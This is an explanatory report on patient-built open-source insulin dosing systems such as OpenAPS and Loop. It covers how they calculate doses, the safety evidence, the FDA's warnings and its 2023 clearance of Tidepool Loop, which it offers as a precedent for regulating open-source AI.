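# Open-source automated insulin dosing and the FDA clearance of Tidepool Loop as a precedent for overseeing open-source AI systems

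## What did patients build, and how does it decide an insulin dose?

Open-source automated insulin dosing is free software that reads a glucose sensor and automatically adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. From 2014, people with type 1 diabetes and their relatives wrote such programs and published the code, but users had to assemble a working system themselves. In January 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of one of these programs. By then thousands of people had used the unauthorised original on themselves or their children. The case is a possible precedent for regulators of open-source AI because they may also find that a system is already in public use before they review it.

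### The disease and the two devices

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. People with the condition have to take insulin for life and work out how much they need. Food raises glucose and insulin lowers it, while exercise, stress and hormones shift the balance from day to day. OpenAPS, the first of the open-source dosing projects, estimated in its launch post that this requires about 300 decisions a day. O'Donnell and Quigley (2026), in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, give a more cautious estimate of dozens, any of which could be a matter of life and death.

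Too much insulin is the faster danger. Glucose falls, the brain runs short of fuel, and the person may become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness. Doctors call it severe hypoglycaemia when the person needs someone else's help to recover, and it can kill within hours, sometimes during sleep. Too little insulin mostly does its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. (A person who gets almost none can still fall acutely ill with diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood, so withholding insulin is not free of risk either.)

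By the early 2010s, two devices had eased the work. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that estimates glucose, typically every five minutes. An insulin pump delivers insulin through a small tube under the skin, both as a slow background supply, called the basal rate, and as larger single doses for meals or high readings, called boluses. The devices did not communicate, so the wearer had to read the CGM, calculate the dose and press the buttons on the pump. "Closing the loop" means having software do this work between the two devices.

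Researchers had automated insulin delivery long before patients did. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* traces the idea to 1964, when Arnold Kadish connected intravenous glucose measurements to syringe pumps. A commercial machine, the Biostator, followed in 1977, but it was so bulky that it was rarely used outside the laboratory. Patients heard for years that a wearable version was nearly ready.

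### From a louder alarm to a closed loop

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, lived alone in Seattle and slept through the low-glucose alarm on her continuous glucose monitor (CGM). She asked the manufacturers for a louder one. According to Make: magazine, they usually answered that the existing alarm woke most people. She could have built her own, but she couldn't get the readings off the device as they came in.

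John Costik, an engineer in Rochester, New York, had solved that problem for his young son. He wrote a program that sent the boy's readings to an online database and from there to a watch Costik wore, according to proto.life's *Medicine Ignored This Insulin Problem. Hackers Solved It*. After he posted about it on Twitter, Lewis and her boyfriend Scott Leibrand, a network engineer, asked for the code, and he gave it to them. Costik's work also contributed to Nightscout, an open-source project for viewing CGM data remotely, which had more than 2,000 users by February 2015. The wider movement took its slogan, #WeAreNotWaiting, from the first D-Data ExChange, a meeting held by the diabetes site DiabetesMine. Omer (2016), in *Empowered citizen ‘health hackers’ who are not waiting*, describes frustration there at waiting for companies to meet patients' needs.

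Lewis and Leibrand first made the loud alarm, then added a web page that alerted Leibrand if Lewis did not respond. Twice within the first weeks, he phoned and woke her when her glucose was low. The page also had buttons for recording what she ate and how much insulin she took. With those records and the CGM data, they could forecast her glucose and recommend an action, though she still had to carry it out. They named this the Do-It-Yourself Pancreas System.

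The system could not yet command the pump. Ben West, another programmer in the community, had spent years reverse-engineering the radio protocol of Medtronic's pumps. Certain older models accepted outside commands because of a security weakness that Medtronic closed in later pumps. Leibrand told a DiabetesMine conference that the couple would close the loop by their wedding day, 1 August 2015. They had it working two weeks after the conference, he said in Quantified Self's *Do It Yourself Diabetes* (2015). A Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a credit card, connected the CGM to the pump.

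Accounts differ on when this happened. The OpenAPS launch post and O'Donnell and Quigley date the closed loop to 2013, with the launch post specifying the fall. Lewis gives December 2014 in Beyond Type 1's *The Future of OpenAPS with Dana Lewis*, after about a year of using the system in its advisory form. An AL.com profile, *Alabamian with diabetes built her own artificial pancreas* (2017), gives the same month. The later date is almost certainly right, because the closed loop depended on Costik's code and Lewis saw his post in November 2013 at the earliest (proto.life puts it in January 2014). The 2013 date probably refers to the alarm project.

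In February 2015 the couple launched OpenAPS (Open Artificial Pancreas System) with a public design and instructions. OpenAPS (2016) counted 22 people using a closed loop at the end of 2015, Make: reported at least 247 in early 2017, and proto.life found 725 in 2018.

Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed a second program, Loop, from the same parts in 2015. Hanselman (2019), in *Open Source Artificial Pancreases will become the new standard of care*, quotes Racklyeft recalling that Loop first ran on a Raspberry Pi, as a set of plug-ins to West's toolkit. It became an iPhone app, which this report calls DIY Loop to distinguish it from the version the FDA later cleared. AndroidAPS ran the OpenAPS algorithm on Android phones, and in Europe it could control newer Bluetooth pumps. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system to join sensor, pump and controller, went on sale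 in June 2017, two and a half years after Lewis's loop.

All of these were hybrid systems in their basic form. The software adjusted the background insulin, and the user still announced meals and took a bolus for them.

### One five-minute cycle of DIY Loop

The cycle begins when a CGM reading reaches the phone. Loop then forecasts glucose over the next six hours, the period for which it treats a dose of insulin as active. Loop builds the forecast from four effects, according to *Glucose Prediction* in LoopKit's documentation.

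The first effect is insulin already delivered. Its action peaks about an hour after a dose and then fades, and Loop counts it relative to the user's scheduled basal rate, which it treats as correct. The second is carbohydrates. The user enters the grams and an estimate of how long the meal will take to absorb, and Loop revises the absorption rate as new glucose readings arrive. The third is a retrospective correction, which compares the forecast for the last half hour with the actual readings and carries part of the error forward, reducing it to zero over an hour. The last is momentum, the slope of the latest three readings, which Loop blends into the first 20 minutes of the forecast.

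Two points on the resulting curve matter most: the lowest value, and the value at the end, which the documentation calls eventual glucose. Loop compares them with settings that the user has entered. These are a correction range, whose midpoint serves as the target, and a lower number, the Glucose Safety Limit. If the curve ends above the range and never dips below it, Loop works out a dose, using a formula from LoopKit's *Automated Adjustments*:

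dose = (eventual glucose − target) ÷ insulin sensitivity

Insulin sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. People on injections do a similar calculation by hand, but they usually use their current glucose reading, whereas Loop uses its forecast.

These numbers are an illustration and not medical advice. A user has a correction range of 100 to 120 mg/dL, which gives a target of 110. Their sensitivity is 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin, their scheduled basal rate is 1 unit an hour, and their personal cap is 3 units an hour. The glucose forecast ends at 190 mg/dL.

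- Correction: (190 − 110) ÷ 40 = 2 units.
- Spread over half an hour: 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 units an hour.
- Added to the scheduled basal: 1 + 4 = 5 units an hour.
- After the user's cap: 3 units an hour.

Loop sends the pump a temporary basal rate of 3 units an hour, valid for 30 minutes, though it usually recalculates before then. After five minutes the pump has delivered a quarter of a unit, about 0.17 of a unit more than the schedule would have given. Once the pump confirms that extra insulin, Loop includes it in the next forecast, which lowers the end of the forecast by roughly 7 mg/dL. If nothing else has changed, the formula now gives 4.7 units an hour, and the cap cuts it to 3 again. If the phone had died just after the first command, the pump would have run at 3 units an hour for the full half hour and then returned to 1. It would have delivered one extra unit in total, half the correction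 the formula had calculated.

With a safety limit of 75 mg/dL, the same user's other possible forecasts lead to quite different commands:

| Forecast | Loop's action | Basal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at 190, never below 100 | Raise, up to the cap | 3 units/hour |
| Ends at 190, dips to 90 on the way | Resume the schedule | 1 unit/hour |
| Ends at 95, never below 75 | Lower | 0.25 units/hour |
| Ends at 190, dips to 65 on the way | Suspend | 0 units/hour |

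The last row can arise when someone takes a bolus for a slow meal such as pizza, and the insulin acts before the food does. Loop suspends delivery no matter how high the curve ends. Suspending delivery for half an hour withholds half a unit of insulin, and after several hours this person's glucose is about 20 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise have been. Suspension cannot remove insulin that the pump has already delivered, so the person may still need to eat sugar.

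The calculation also depends on accurate settings. If the user's sensitivity were set to 40 but was actually 80, the formula would give twice the insulin needed. The retrospective correction would offset some of the resulting error, and the cap would limit how quickly it built up.

DIY Loop has a second mode, Automatic Bolus, which immediately delivers a share of the computed dose, 40% by default. In the example, that is 0.8 units, whereas the capped basal rate would have delivered 0.25 units over five minutes. The basal cap does not apply to these boluses, which have their own maximum, so the user's choice of mode can matter as much as the forecast.

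### The limits built into OpenAPS

Lewis and Leibrand wrote their first algorithm, oref0, assuming it would go wrong. The OpenAPS reference design describes an untested system that had to stay safe even if it lost communications or a bug made it send the same command repeatedly.

Pumps limit the size of a single bolus but generally not how often one may follow another, so a program stuck in a loop could deliver a lethal dose. For that reason, oref0 cannot give a bolus. Temporary basal commands do not add up in this way, because if the program sends the same command ten times, the pump still runs at the same rate, for slightly longer.

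The rate has a ceiling, which is the lowest of three figures: the maximum set on the pump, three times the highest basal rate in the user's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled at that moment. For a user with a current rate of 1 unit an hour, a daily peak of 1.2 and a pump maximum of 5, the ceiling is 3.6 units an hour. The designers wanted any overdose to build slowly enough for the user to offset it with fast-acting carbohydrates. This standard is sensible for someone who is awake but weaker at night. Lewis began the project because she slept through alarms, so users have to rely more on the automatic suspension while they sleep.

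Every temporary command also expires. OpenAPS sets each one so that the pump could finish it and return to its normal programme without further instructions, and the user should still be in a safe range. OpenAPS also returns the pump to that programme, which is ordinary pump therapy with the usual risks, when information is missing or contradictory. For example, if it forecasts low glucose while glucose is rising, it cancels its adjustment and waits.

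OpenAPS also limits how much insulin it may build up beyond the user's own boluses, and this limit is zero by default. Until the user changes it, the system mostly withholds insulin to prevent lows and does not treat highs. AndroidAPS built this caution into a series of "objectives" that users complete in stages. According to AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features*, the app only makes suggestions until the user has finished the fifth objective, and in the sixth it may reduce insulin but not correct a high.

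The more advanced version, oref1, drops the ban on boluses and gives very small ones around meals. To make up for the lost protection, it first sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to offset the dose if the food stops absorbing. It then checks the pump's history and reservoir to confirm that it has counted all the insulin delivered, and gives no more than a third of what it calculates the user needs. Even if two controllers dosed at once by mistake, they would together deliver at most two thirds of that amount.

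The designers deliberately reused the calculations that patients and clinics already knew, and no part of the dosing calculation uses a model trained on data. The core estimate in oref0 is current glucose minus sensitivity times the insulin still active, which a user can check on paper. For example, a reading of 180 mg/dL with 1.5 units active and a sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit gives an estimate of 120 mg/dL.

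### Why users had to build it themselves

Patients had to assemble OpenAPS and DIY Loop themselves. LoopKit's *Loop for iOS* describes Loop as an "app template" that is "highly experimental" and not approved for therapy. The user compiles the app from source code, finds a compatible pump and enters the settings. For years, the pump had to be a second-hand Medtronic that was out of warranty and old enough to have the security flaw. DIY Loop also needed a RileyLink, a small radio bridge between the phone and the pump.

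The law was one reason, because Lewis understood that making and distributing a device would break federal rules, while nothing prevented her from putting a blueprint on the internet. Leibrand, Costik and West were among a group that met FDA officials in late 2014. According to proto.life, the hackers seemed to fall outside the agency's authority as long as they sold nothing, shipped no hardware and gave no medical advice. But a download with a default dosing protocol might have brought them under it, and Lewis told Quantified Self that she thought the FDA saw sharing code as a grey area. The arrangement depended on the agency's restraint, and no court or formal ruling had settled the question.

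Safety was the other reason, and it made Lewis more hesitant about openness than the movement's slogan suggests. In her talk *We Are Not Waiting*, she declined to simply hand over her code because she did not think that was the safest approach, and offered documents and coaching instead. Comstock's *Tired of regulatory delays, hacker patients build their own diabetes tech* reports her saying on a conference panel that an operator has to know "the 20 ways it’s going to break", and that publishing all of the code would therefore be wrong. She may have meant only her own system, since the OpenAPS launch post already pointed to a reference implementation on GitHub. On the same panel, Courtney Lias of the FDA worried that people who copy a system they did not design may not understand its limits.

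Building the system was supposed to close that gap, because someone who had assembled it with help from experienced users online would have some idea of what it did and what to do when it stopped. Kenneth Stack, who had built a system for his son, told the panel that the effort was "a nice barrier to entry".

The need for spare time, money and confidence with software also kept people out. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new users in the United States. Of those who gave their household income, 70% reported at least $100,000 a year, and about 85% of the users (or, for children, their parents) had a university degree. The participants were volunteers, so the figures may exaggerate how wealthy and educated Loop users were, but these barriers do not select for medical judgement.

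Lum and colleagues estimated from RileyLink orders that Loop had grown to as many as 9,000 users worldwide by February 2020.

From the start, the founders of OpenAPS wanted commercial systems as well as self-built ones. In their launch post, they offered the design to commercial manufacturers and said they hoped for an FDA-approved algorithm that companies could adopt with little extra regulatory work. In October 2018 Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes diabetes software, announced that it would take Loop to the FDA and deliver it as a supported app for pumps still under warranty. Schwamb joined Tidepool's staff to work on the app, as did Katie DiSimone, who had written much of the guidance that users relied on to build their own systems.

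## How safe was it, and how have regulators and doctors treated it?

Tidepool needed evidence that DIY Loop was safe before it could take the app to the FDA, and thousands of people were already using it at home. In January 2019 the Jaeb Center for Health Research, a clinical research organisation in Florida, began enrolling users in the Loop Observational Study, with Tidepool as a partner. The researchers did not tell participants how to use Loop and offered no technical support, so the results reflect how people used the software on their own.

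### The Loop Observational Study

The fullest results are in the summary of Tidepool's FDA application, which Innolitics has republished. The researchers enrolled 1,127 people, ruled out 255 as ineligible and followed the other 872, who used Loop for a combined 483 years. Participants' phones uploaded sensor and dosing data automatically, and participants answered a weekly survey about severe hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis, hospital stays and faulty devices.

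| | New to Loop | Already using Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 606 | 266 |
| Person-years of use | 314 | 169 |
| Time in range at the start | 67% | 78% |
| Time in range during the study | 73% | 78–79% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia during the study | 71 events | 24 events |
| Rate per 100 person-years | 22.6 | 14.2 |
| Events with a seizure or loss of consciousness | 11 | 7 |
| Events judged related to Loop | 0 | 4 |

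For the new users, a gain of six percentage points meant almost an hour and a half more time in range each day. There are good reasons to credit Loop with much of this gain. Sensors measured glucose before and after the switch, so the result did not depend on anyone's memory. In their paper on the new users' first six months, Lum and colleagues reported that the improvement appeared on the first day and lasted. Time in range also rose more at night, from 66% to 76%, than during the day, from 67% to 72%, as one would expect if the software was responsible, because a sleeping user does not make adjustments.

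The gain was also close to what commercial systems achieved. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 3,141 people using Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in everyday life, in which time in range rose from 66% to 73%.

The FDA summary is inconsistent about ketoacidosis. Its table lists no cases among new users, but its text reports one in 12 months. Lum and colleagues found no confirmed cases, but they followed fewer people for a shorter time and counted only cases that involved a night in hospital. Most likely, one new user did develop ketoacidosis and the table omits the case because nobody attributed it to Loop. The two accounts also differ on severe hypoglycaemia, with Lum and colleagues attributing one new user's event to Loop and the FDA summary attributing none.

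### How much of the fall in severe hypoglycaemia was due to Loop?

Before starting Loop, the new users reported 181.5 severe hypoglycaemia events per 100 person-years. The rate fell eightfold, to 22.6, during the study. Loop may well have prevented some of these events, but the study cannot show how many because it had no control group of similar people who continued without Loop.

The two rates also came from different kinds of data. For the earlier one, participants recalled how many events they had had in the previous three months, and nobody checked their answers. Once the study began, the researchers reviewed each report and counted it only if the description fitted severe hypoglycaemia. This would have lowered the second rate even if nothing else had changed. (Weekly reminders probably worked in the other direction, by catching events that people would otherwise have forgotten.)

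A small number of people also had a large effect on the starting rate. Among the 545 new users in Lum and colleagues' paper who answered the question, 82% recalled no events. Another 29 people, about 5%, had three or more each and together accounted for 162 of the 247 events. The researchers converted the three-month count into a yearly rate, which assumes that those 29 people would have kept having events just as often.

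Some participants who had a bad run of lows before joining would probably have improved even without Loop. People who have an unusually bad three months tend to do better in the next three, because part of the bad spell was chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, matters more when people choose when to join, as they did here, since a run of frightening lows is a reason to try Loop. Participants with recent events did remain at higher risk during the study, so chance cannot fully explain their earlier lows.

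The summary's comparison with ordinary patients shows a much smaller difference. In their first three months on Loop, 5% of users had at least one severe event, compared with 6% over three months in the T1D Exchange, a registry of patients at American diabetes clinics. Either Loop brought an unusually high-risk group down to an ordinary level of risk, or the group's risk was never as high as the recalled figures suggest. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, but it gives some reassurance that unsupervised use was not causing severe lows on a large scale.

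However, severe hypoglycaemia was more common among Loop users than in trials of commercial systems. The main MiniMed 670G trial, for example, had no cases among 124 people over three months. Lum and colleagues point out that some of those trials excluded people with recent severe hypoglycaemia, and that trial staff supervised participants closely. Their own study left out 241 of the 799 new users who had enrolled, nearly all because they had supplied little or no data, and another 77 stopped sending Loop data within six months. Only 15 of those 77 are known to have given up Loop. If people who had a bad experience were more likely to be missing from the data, the results are too favourable.

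### Two randomised trials and six pigs

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, but for years there were no such trials. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* (Morrison, Chong and colleagues, 2022) found 62 papers and conference abstracts on open-source systems up to the end of 2021, none of which reported a randomised trial. Six of the cohort studies named factors that might have distorted their results, but none corrected for them.

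The first large trial was CREATE, which Burnside, Dana Lewis (the founder of OpenAPS) and colleagues ran in New Zealand and published in 2022. They randomly assigned 44 people to a version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and CGM with no automation. About half of the participants were children. Over 24 weeks, time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with AndroidAPS and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Two people left the AndroidAPS group because of connection problems. The control group then used AndroidAPS for 24 weeks, and its time in range also improved.

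Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis during the randomised phase. The AndroidAPS group's experience amounts to about 20 person-years. At the rate seen among new Loop users, the group would have had four or five episodes of severe hypoglycaemia in that time. Having none is encouraging, but 20 person-years is too little experience to reveal a rare failure.

In the second, much smaller trial, Nanayakkara and colleagues had 20 adults use AndroidAPS for four weeks and conventional pump therapy for another four. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) reports an average time in range of 76.6% with AndroidAPS and 58.0% without it. But participants had no CGM to guide them during the conventional phase, so some of the difference may have come from being able to see their glucose. There were no serious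 adverse events, but the participants used AndroidAPS for a combined total of only about a year and a half.

Both trials tested AndroidAPS, with its OpenAPS algorithm, not Loop. An experiment on pigs shows why evidence about one system can't be assumed to apply to the other. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* (Lal, Maikawa and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in six diabetic pigs with CGMs and insulin pumps, running first AndroidAPS and then Loop without entering any meals into either system. The pigs spent 58% of the time in range on AndroidAPS and 35% on Loop. Overnight, the figures were 90% and 22%. Around the midday meal, the pigs also had low glucose for more of the time on Loop, 10% compared with 1.4% on AndroidAPS.

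This is probably because Loop makes a single forecast that relies on the meals a user enters, while the OpenAPS algorithm makes several, including one for a meal the user hasn't entered. The OpenAPS algorithm can also give small boluses when glucose rises for no recorded reason.

This does not make Loop the worse choice for people, because its users normally announce their meals and insulin acts faster in pigs than in humans. The researchers always tested AndroidAPS first, so changes in the pigs over time could have affected the comparison, and Lewis co-wrote the study. But the two programs used the same kind of sensor and the same basic settings, and still behaved very differently once the researchers removed one input.

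Lal and colleagues used pigs partly because regulatory restrictions made these algorithms hard to study in humans outside observational research. Researchers needed permission to test a system on volunteers, even though patients could build one and use it on themselves the same day.

### The 2019 overdose and the FDA's warning

On 17 May 2019, while the Loop study was still enrolling, the FDA issued its first warning about home-built dosing systems. It had received one report of an insulin overdose that required medical treatment.

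*Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks* (Mulero, 2019) reports that the patient wore an authorised glucose sensor, but an unauthorised product converted its electrical signal into glucose values using an algorithm that the FDA had not evaluated. The product repeatedly sent readings that were too high, and the dosing system delivered too much insulin. The FDA could not tell whether the readings alone had caused the overdose or whether the dosing software had also malfunctioned.

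The OpenAPS developers said that the patient lived outside the United States and had combined Abbott's FreeStyle Libre sensor with a reader called MiaoMiao and an unspecified version of the OpenAPS algorithm. They had tried to find out more but failed. In a joint statement with the Loop and AndroidAPS projects, they said that the patient had recovered and asked users to report any adverse events.

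If faulty readings caused the overdose, good dosing code cannot fully remove the risk. The caps in OpenAPS can slow an overdose, but they cannot detect a reading that is plausible but false. One report is also not enough to estimate how often such overdoses happen. Manufacturers have to report serious events to the FDA, but a home-built system has no manufacturer, so the agency depended on patients and doctors to report them.

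The FDA advised patients to use only devices and components that it had reviewed. JDRF, the main American charity for type 1 diabetes research, took a softer line. In *JDRF Statement on FDA Safety Warning for DIY Systems*, its chief executive, Kowalski, called the warning "not unexpected" and urged people to report problems, but said that everyone considering a home-built system should weigh the risks and benefits for themselves. He wanted the FDA to review and approve versions of these systems so that patients would have more options.

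The warning left the legal position of people who publish dosing code unclear. FDA officials accused manufacturers of illegally marketing unauthorised devices and components. They said patients who combined devices were taking a risk, but did not mention publishing code. The agency had left the developers alone until then, according to AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas*. The projects were still openly releasing new versions in 2026, so no enforcement action has shut them down.

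### From liability worries to clinical guidance

Doctors also had to deal with patients who arrived at clinics with systems that nobody had prescribed. Morrison and colleagues found that professional bodies in Europe and Australia gave conflicting advice. Some put the patient's choice first, while others warned doctors that actively supporting these systems could expose them to civil or even criminal liability.

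In a British survey of 317 diabetes professionals, only 2% considered the systems dangerous and 55% were willing to support people who used them, but 91% would not raise the subject with a patient. According to Wilkinson and de Bock, 47% would consider using one if they had type 1 diabetes themselves. These results suggest that fear of the software was not the main obstacle.

American guidance is now more supportive. The American Diabetes Association (ADA) released its 2026 Standards of Care on 8 December 2025, dropping the treatment prerequisites for starting automated insulin delivery, according to ACP's *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025). The ADA recommends that clinicians "support and provide diabetes management advice" to people who use open-source systems, as quoted in Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*. A year earlier, it had raised the evidence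 grade for this advice from E (expert opinion) to B (support from well-conducted cohort studies). The 2026 edition keeps the B grade and adds a multicentre randomised trial to the evidence it cites.

The ADA makes this recommendation for people who already use a system and does not ask clinicians to start anyone on one. It is still more positive than the FDA was in 2019. A passage reproduced by Loop and Learn (2025), a newsletter for users, calls the Loop and OpenAPS algorithms "safe and effective technologies" and advises professionals to help patients tune their settings, which are the same as those on an ordinary pump. Diabetes Canada also gives clinicians a framework for comparing open-source and commercial systems, starting with how each one calculates insulin. Loop and Learn's directory of clinicians willing to help reached 400 entries in December 2025.

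Nobody knows exactly how many people use these systems. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, a study of children in British Columbia, reports that at least 3,262 people had identified themselves as users by March 2024 and that the true number is probably higher. It almost certainly is, because RileyLink orders suggested as many as 9,000 users of Loop alone in 2020. Counting those orders no longer works because some newer pumps connect directly to the phone, without a RileyLink.

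Volunteers still maintain several versions. DIY Loop 3.10.0 came out on 10 January 2026 with support for a new 15-day glucose sensor, according to Loop and Learn (2026). AndroidAPS developers were testing a connection to another commercial pump, Tandem's Mobi. Developers were also actively working on Trio, a newer iPhone app that uses the OpenAPS algorithm, and had written guides for people switching to it from Loop.

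Volunteers also do the work of keeping users safe. In the same January edition, the newsletter advised readers to wait for the all-clear before installing a major iPhone update, and gave the lot number of a batch of pump pods that had been failing. It also told them to rebuild Loop once a month if the automatic build did not run. Rebuilding takes five clicks in a web browser, so at least for routine updates, it is no longer much of a test of whether users understand the app.

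The software may also change more fundamentally. At a developers' meeting in Vancouver in late 2025, one contributor reported progress on a dosing system based on machine learning. That system would need its own safety evidence, because the AndroidAPS trials tested hand-written rules.

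## What did the FDA clear in 2023, and how did it reach patients?

On 23 January 2023 the FDA allowed one organisation, Tidepool, to market its own version of DIY Loop, on prescription, to people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes, but DIY Loop itself remained unauthorised.

### How dosing software became a separate device

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A type of device that nobody sold before 28 May 1976 automatically starts in class III, the highest, even if its actual risk is low. Its maker then needs premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) describes an alternative called De Novo classification, in which a company asks the FDA to move its new device to a lower class. A moderate-risk device moves to class II, and the FDA writes special controls, which are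 binding requirements for every device of that type.

Later companies can take a shorter route. They name an earlier device as their predicate, show that their own is substantially equivalent to it, and meet the same special controls. If the FDA agrees, it grants 510(k) clearance.

A device can be "substantially equivalent" to its predicate and still differ from it significantly. Tidepool Loop's predicate was Control-IQ, dosing software from the pump maker Tandem. Control-IQ forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, while Loop forecasts it six hours ahead. Control-IQ also runs inside a pump and gives correction boluses automatically, whereas Tidepool Loop runs on an iPhone and requires the user to confirm them.

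For years this route was of little use to anyone who made only the software. When the FDA authorised Tandem's pump, it explained that it had previously either cleared pumps as stand-alone devices or approved them as part of a single, fixed class III system. Tidepool expected that adding each new pump to Loop would require a full class III application, with clinical trials. Three FDA decisions changed this by giving each part of the system its own category.

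| Part | First device in the category | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dexcom G6 | 27 March 2018 |
| Pump | Tandem t:slim X2 | 14 February 2019 |
| Controller | Tandem Control-IQ | 13 December 2019 |

(The date for the pump is that of the FDA's announcement, as given in the American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of first interoperable insulin pump* (2019).)

Unless the FDA accepts an alternative, the special controls also require an interoperable controller to take readings only from a sensor in the new category and send commands only to a pump in the new category. The sensors must meet the numerical accuracy limits in the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). In the maker's study of adults, for example, no blood sample may show glucose below 70 mg/dL when the sensor reads above 180. That error would be especially dangerous because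 dosing software would respond by giving more insulin to someone whose glucose was already low. The 2019 overdose also involved readings that were too high.

Control-IQ came installed on Tandem's pump, but the FDA classified it as a software-only device. An organisation that made no hardware could therefore use it as a predicate.

### From the first meeting to clearance

Tidepool first met the FDA about Loop on 4 May 2018, before it had announced the project. In August 2018 they met to discuss the protocol for the Loop Observational Study, five months before the first participants enrolled. In January 2019 Tidepool proposed its own definition of a dosing controller and its own special controls, eleven months before the FDA settled the official ones. Tidepool has published agendas, agency-approved minutes and many of its submissions.

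At a meeting in June 2019, Tidepool presented a list of the changes it expected to make to DIY Loop and an analysis of the problems logged on GitHub, where volunteers maintain the code, including how they had resolved them. This public record gave Tidepool a catalogue of failures from real use for its application, which a company starting from nothing would not have had.

In December 2018, the Helmsley Charitable Trust and JDRF committed $6 million to developing Tidepool Loop, according to JDRF's *Tidepool to Develop Tidepool Loop with New $6M Funding Commitment* (2018).

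The FDA received the application on 17 December 2020 and cleared it 767 days later, according to the 510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop*. The agency had taken 151 days to classify Control-IQ, the first device of its kind. Howard Look, Tidepool's chief executive, partly blamed the pandemic, telling T1D Exchange that the agency had been "turned inside out" and that Tidepool had a lot to learn as a first-time applicant. Some of the delay was probably Tidepool's own working time. The FDA's clearance letter refers to a submission dated 26 May 2022, which suggests that Tidepool sent new or revised material 17 months into the review.

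### What Tidepool added to DIY Loop

Tidepool kept DIY Loop's algorithm but put limits on the settings. According to its summary for the FDA, users can set the correction range between 87 and 180 mg/dL and the Glucose Safety Limit between 67 and 110 mg/dL. The safety limit also cannot be higher than the bottom of the correction range. Within those bounds, the app warns users who choose a correction range outside 100 to 115 mg/dL or a safety limit outside 74 to 80 mg/dL. The user in the earlier example, with a range of 100 to 120 and a safety limit of 75, would see a warning about the range but could keep it.

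The cleared app also has no equivalent of DIY Loop's Automatic Bolus mode, which gives part of a correction dose without the user's confirmation. The prescription covers two brands of rapid-acting insulin and excludes pregnant women, people on dialysis and people taking certain other diabetes drugs. It also excludes children under six, although the youngest participant in the observational study was one year old.

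Most of the other additions were ways of finding faults and assigning responsibility for them. The special controls determined much of this work.

| Special controls require | Tidepool supplied |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against identified hazards | A hazard analysis covering the app, the phone and connected devices |
| Software testing | More than 2,900 automated tests, plus manual tests |
| A usability study | A simulated-use study with 51 people, after nine earlier rounds |
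| A record of critical events | Time-stamped logs of doses, settings and user entries |
| Training | Compulsory lessons in the app, a follow-up within days, and materials for prescribers |
| Duties after launch | A plan for who investigates and reports complaints, malfunctions and adverse events |

In the hazard analysis, Tidepool listed what could reasonably go wrong, linked each hazard to a feature that controlled it, and showed that the feature worked. The automated tests ran every time Tidepool built the app from its source code. They used simulated sensors and pumps, so testers could drain a battery, empty a reservoir or trigger an error without putting anyone at risk. If a programmer's change broke a safeguard, the tests had a good chance of catching it before the new version reached a patient.

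Tidepool also gave the FDA a list of every software component in the product, including the open-source ones. The list included version details for each component and whether its supplier still supported it. The agency reviewed this list and the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system.

Look told T1D Exchange that Tidepool had brought the DIY code into its existing quality management system, the procedures a manufacturer uses to review, approve and record every change to a device. The FDA reminded Tidepool in its letter that the law requires these procedures. Tidepool could still adopt volunteers' improvements, but it had to test and approve each one and was responsible for the result.

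### The evidence from 175 people

Nobody had used Tidepool Loop in a clinical study. The FDA instead accepted data on DIY Loop, and Tidepool argued that its changes made the app safer. The Loop Observational Study had followed 872 people, but many of them did not meet Tidepool Loop's requirements for age, insulin or settings. The FDA's decision summary therefore gives separate results for the 175 who were at least six years old, used one of the two permitted insulins, and kept their settings within Tidepool's limits at least 90% of the time.

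In this group, average time in range rose from 62% to 70%, a gain of almost two hours a day. The gain came from less time with high glucose, and time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed. The two averages do not cover exactly the same people, because only 128 participants had enough sensor data from the start of the study, compared with 171 for the following six months.

Severe hypoglycaemia is harder to interpret because the rate before the study relied on participants' memories. They had 23 episodes in six months, a rate of 42.3 per 100 person-years, compared with 192 in the three months before the study. Reviewers attributed one of the 23 episodes to Loop, and none caused a seizure or loss of consciousness.

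The rate was still nearly twice the 22.6 found among all new Loop users over a longer follow-up. Just 14 people had all 23 episodes, so chance could easily explain the difference. But there is no sign in these data that staying within Tidepool's limits reduced severe lows. Among participants aged 14 to 17, the rate roughly doubled after they joined the study, from 42.1 to 88.8, but there were only 19 of them, and two had all five episodes.

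The FDA acknowledged these weaknesses, writing that the participants were mostly white, with relatively high education and income, and that adolescents were underrepresented. There were also too few participants to compare rates of ketoacidosis and severe hypoglycaemia. The agency concluded that the balance of risk and benefit in the wider population was still uncertain. It said it would order a follow-up study, known as postmarket surveillance, once the product was in use.

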